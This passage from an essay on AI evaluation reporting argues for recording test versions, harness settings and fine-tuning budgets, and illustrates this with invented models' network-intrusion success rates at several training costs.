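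The test can change as well as the system being tested. In January 2026, ETS introduced a new TOEFL scale from 1 to 6 with a two-year transition, and by the end of it every score from before the change will have expired. Benchmark scores have no such expiry date, so a report should also identify the version of the test and its scoring rules.

### The case against so much detail

Developers release models too often for an evaluator to repeat every test for every combination of indices. Iacono considers a full rerun after every release expensive and often unnecessary, and suggests retesting a small "sentinel" set of cases chosen because they could change the conclusion.

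A small sample can be enough to detect a large change. Suppose the evaluator runs Heron 2.1 on 20 of the networks, chosen at random. If the new version could break into half of such networks under the same conditions, the chance of seeing three or fewer successes would be about 0.1%. Three or fewer successes would therefore be strong evidence against a jump that large, but the sample could easily miss a rise from 9% to 20%. Iacono acknowledges that it is still an open question whether small sets generally predict the results of full reruns.

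Recording the checkpoint, harness and token limit used in a test takes much less work than retesting, because the evaluator already knows them and software can save them automatically. Reuel and colleagues built their tool to extract information from existing records because evaluators have seldom adopted forms they must fill in by hand.

Another objection is that a minister or a hospital manager wants to know whether the model is dangerous, and a paragraph of conditions does not tell them. All the policy specialists Reuel and colleagues interviewed asked for clear takeaways. Jo and Wilson consider a similar defense of simple scores, that they are easy to compute and communicate. They reply that stating the assumptions behind a score need not slow anyone down.

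A short answer can contain the most important indices. For Heron 2, the evaluator could write, "As of November 2026, we could not get this version to break into more than about one test network in ten, even after $10,000 of extra training." The rest can go underneath. The tool that Reuel and colleagues built similarly shows a plain-language summary by default and offers a technical view for readers who want it.

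The hardest objection concerns the budget. Nobody can show that $10,000 is the right limit and $20,000 is not, and a developer could choose whichever figure makes its model look safe. Evaluators can largely avoid the problem by reporting performance at several levels of training effort, much as Vergara-Browne and colleagues did with their budgets in bits. Suppose the evaluator extends the tests of Heron 2 to $100,000 and compares it with another invented model, Egret:

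| Cost of fine-tuning | Heron 2 | Egret |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3% | 8% |
| $1,000 | 4% | 9% |
| $10,000 | 9% | 9% |
| $100,000 | 42% | 10% |

A report that gave only the results for $10,000 would make the models look equally safe. The full curves show that a well-funded group could get far more from Heron 2, while a person with no money for training would do better with Egret. Training one copy at each of the three paid levels to produce these curves costs $111,000, only 11% more than the largest run alone.

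A report can also plot how a model's score changes with the effort spent at the time of use. McCaslin and colleagues illustrate this with invented figures for a model that scores 47.3% in a standard test, 52.6% with better software around it, and 63.7% when it also gets more tokens and time and the evaluator keeps the best of five answers. Because the last step changes several things at once, readers could not tell which produced the gain. The curve would be more informative if the evaluator changed one thing at a time.

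Every point on a curve is only a lower bound, and the next tenfold increase in spending may bring gains even after a flat stretch, as Heron 2's jump after $10,000 shows. For dangerous skills, attackers could also use a detailed curve to work out how much they need to spend. McCaslin and colleagues recommend that developers give the details of such curves to an independent body, which then adds a statement to the public report.

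A regulator who needs a yes or no must still choose a point on the curve, but may be better able than the evaluator to judge what resources likely attackers would have.
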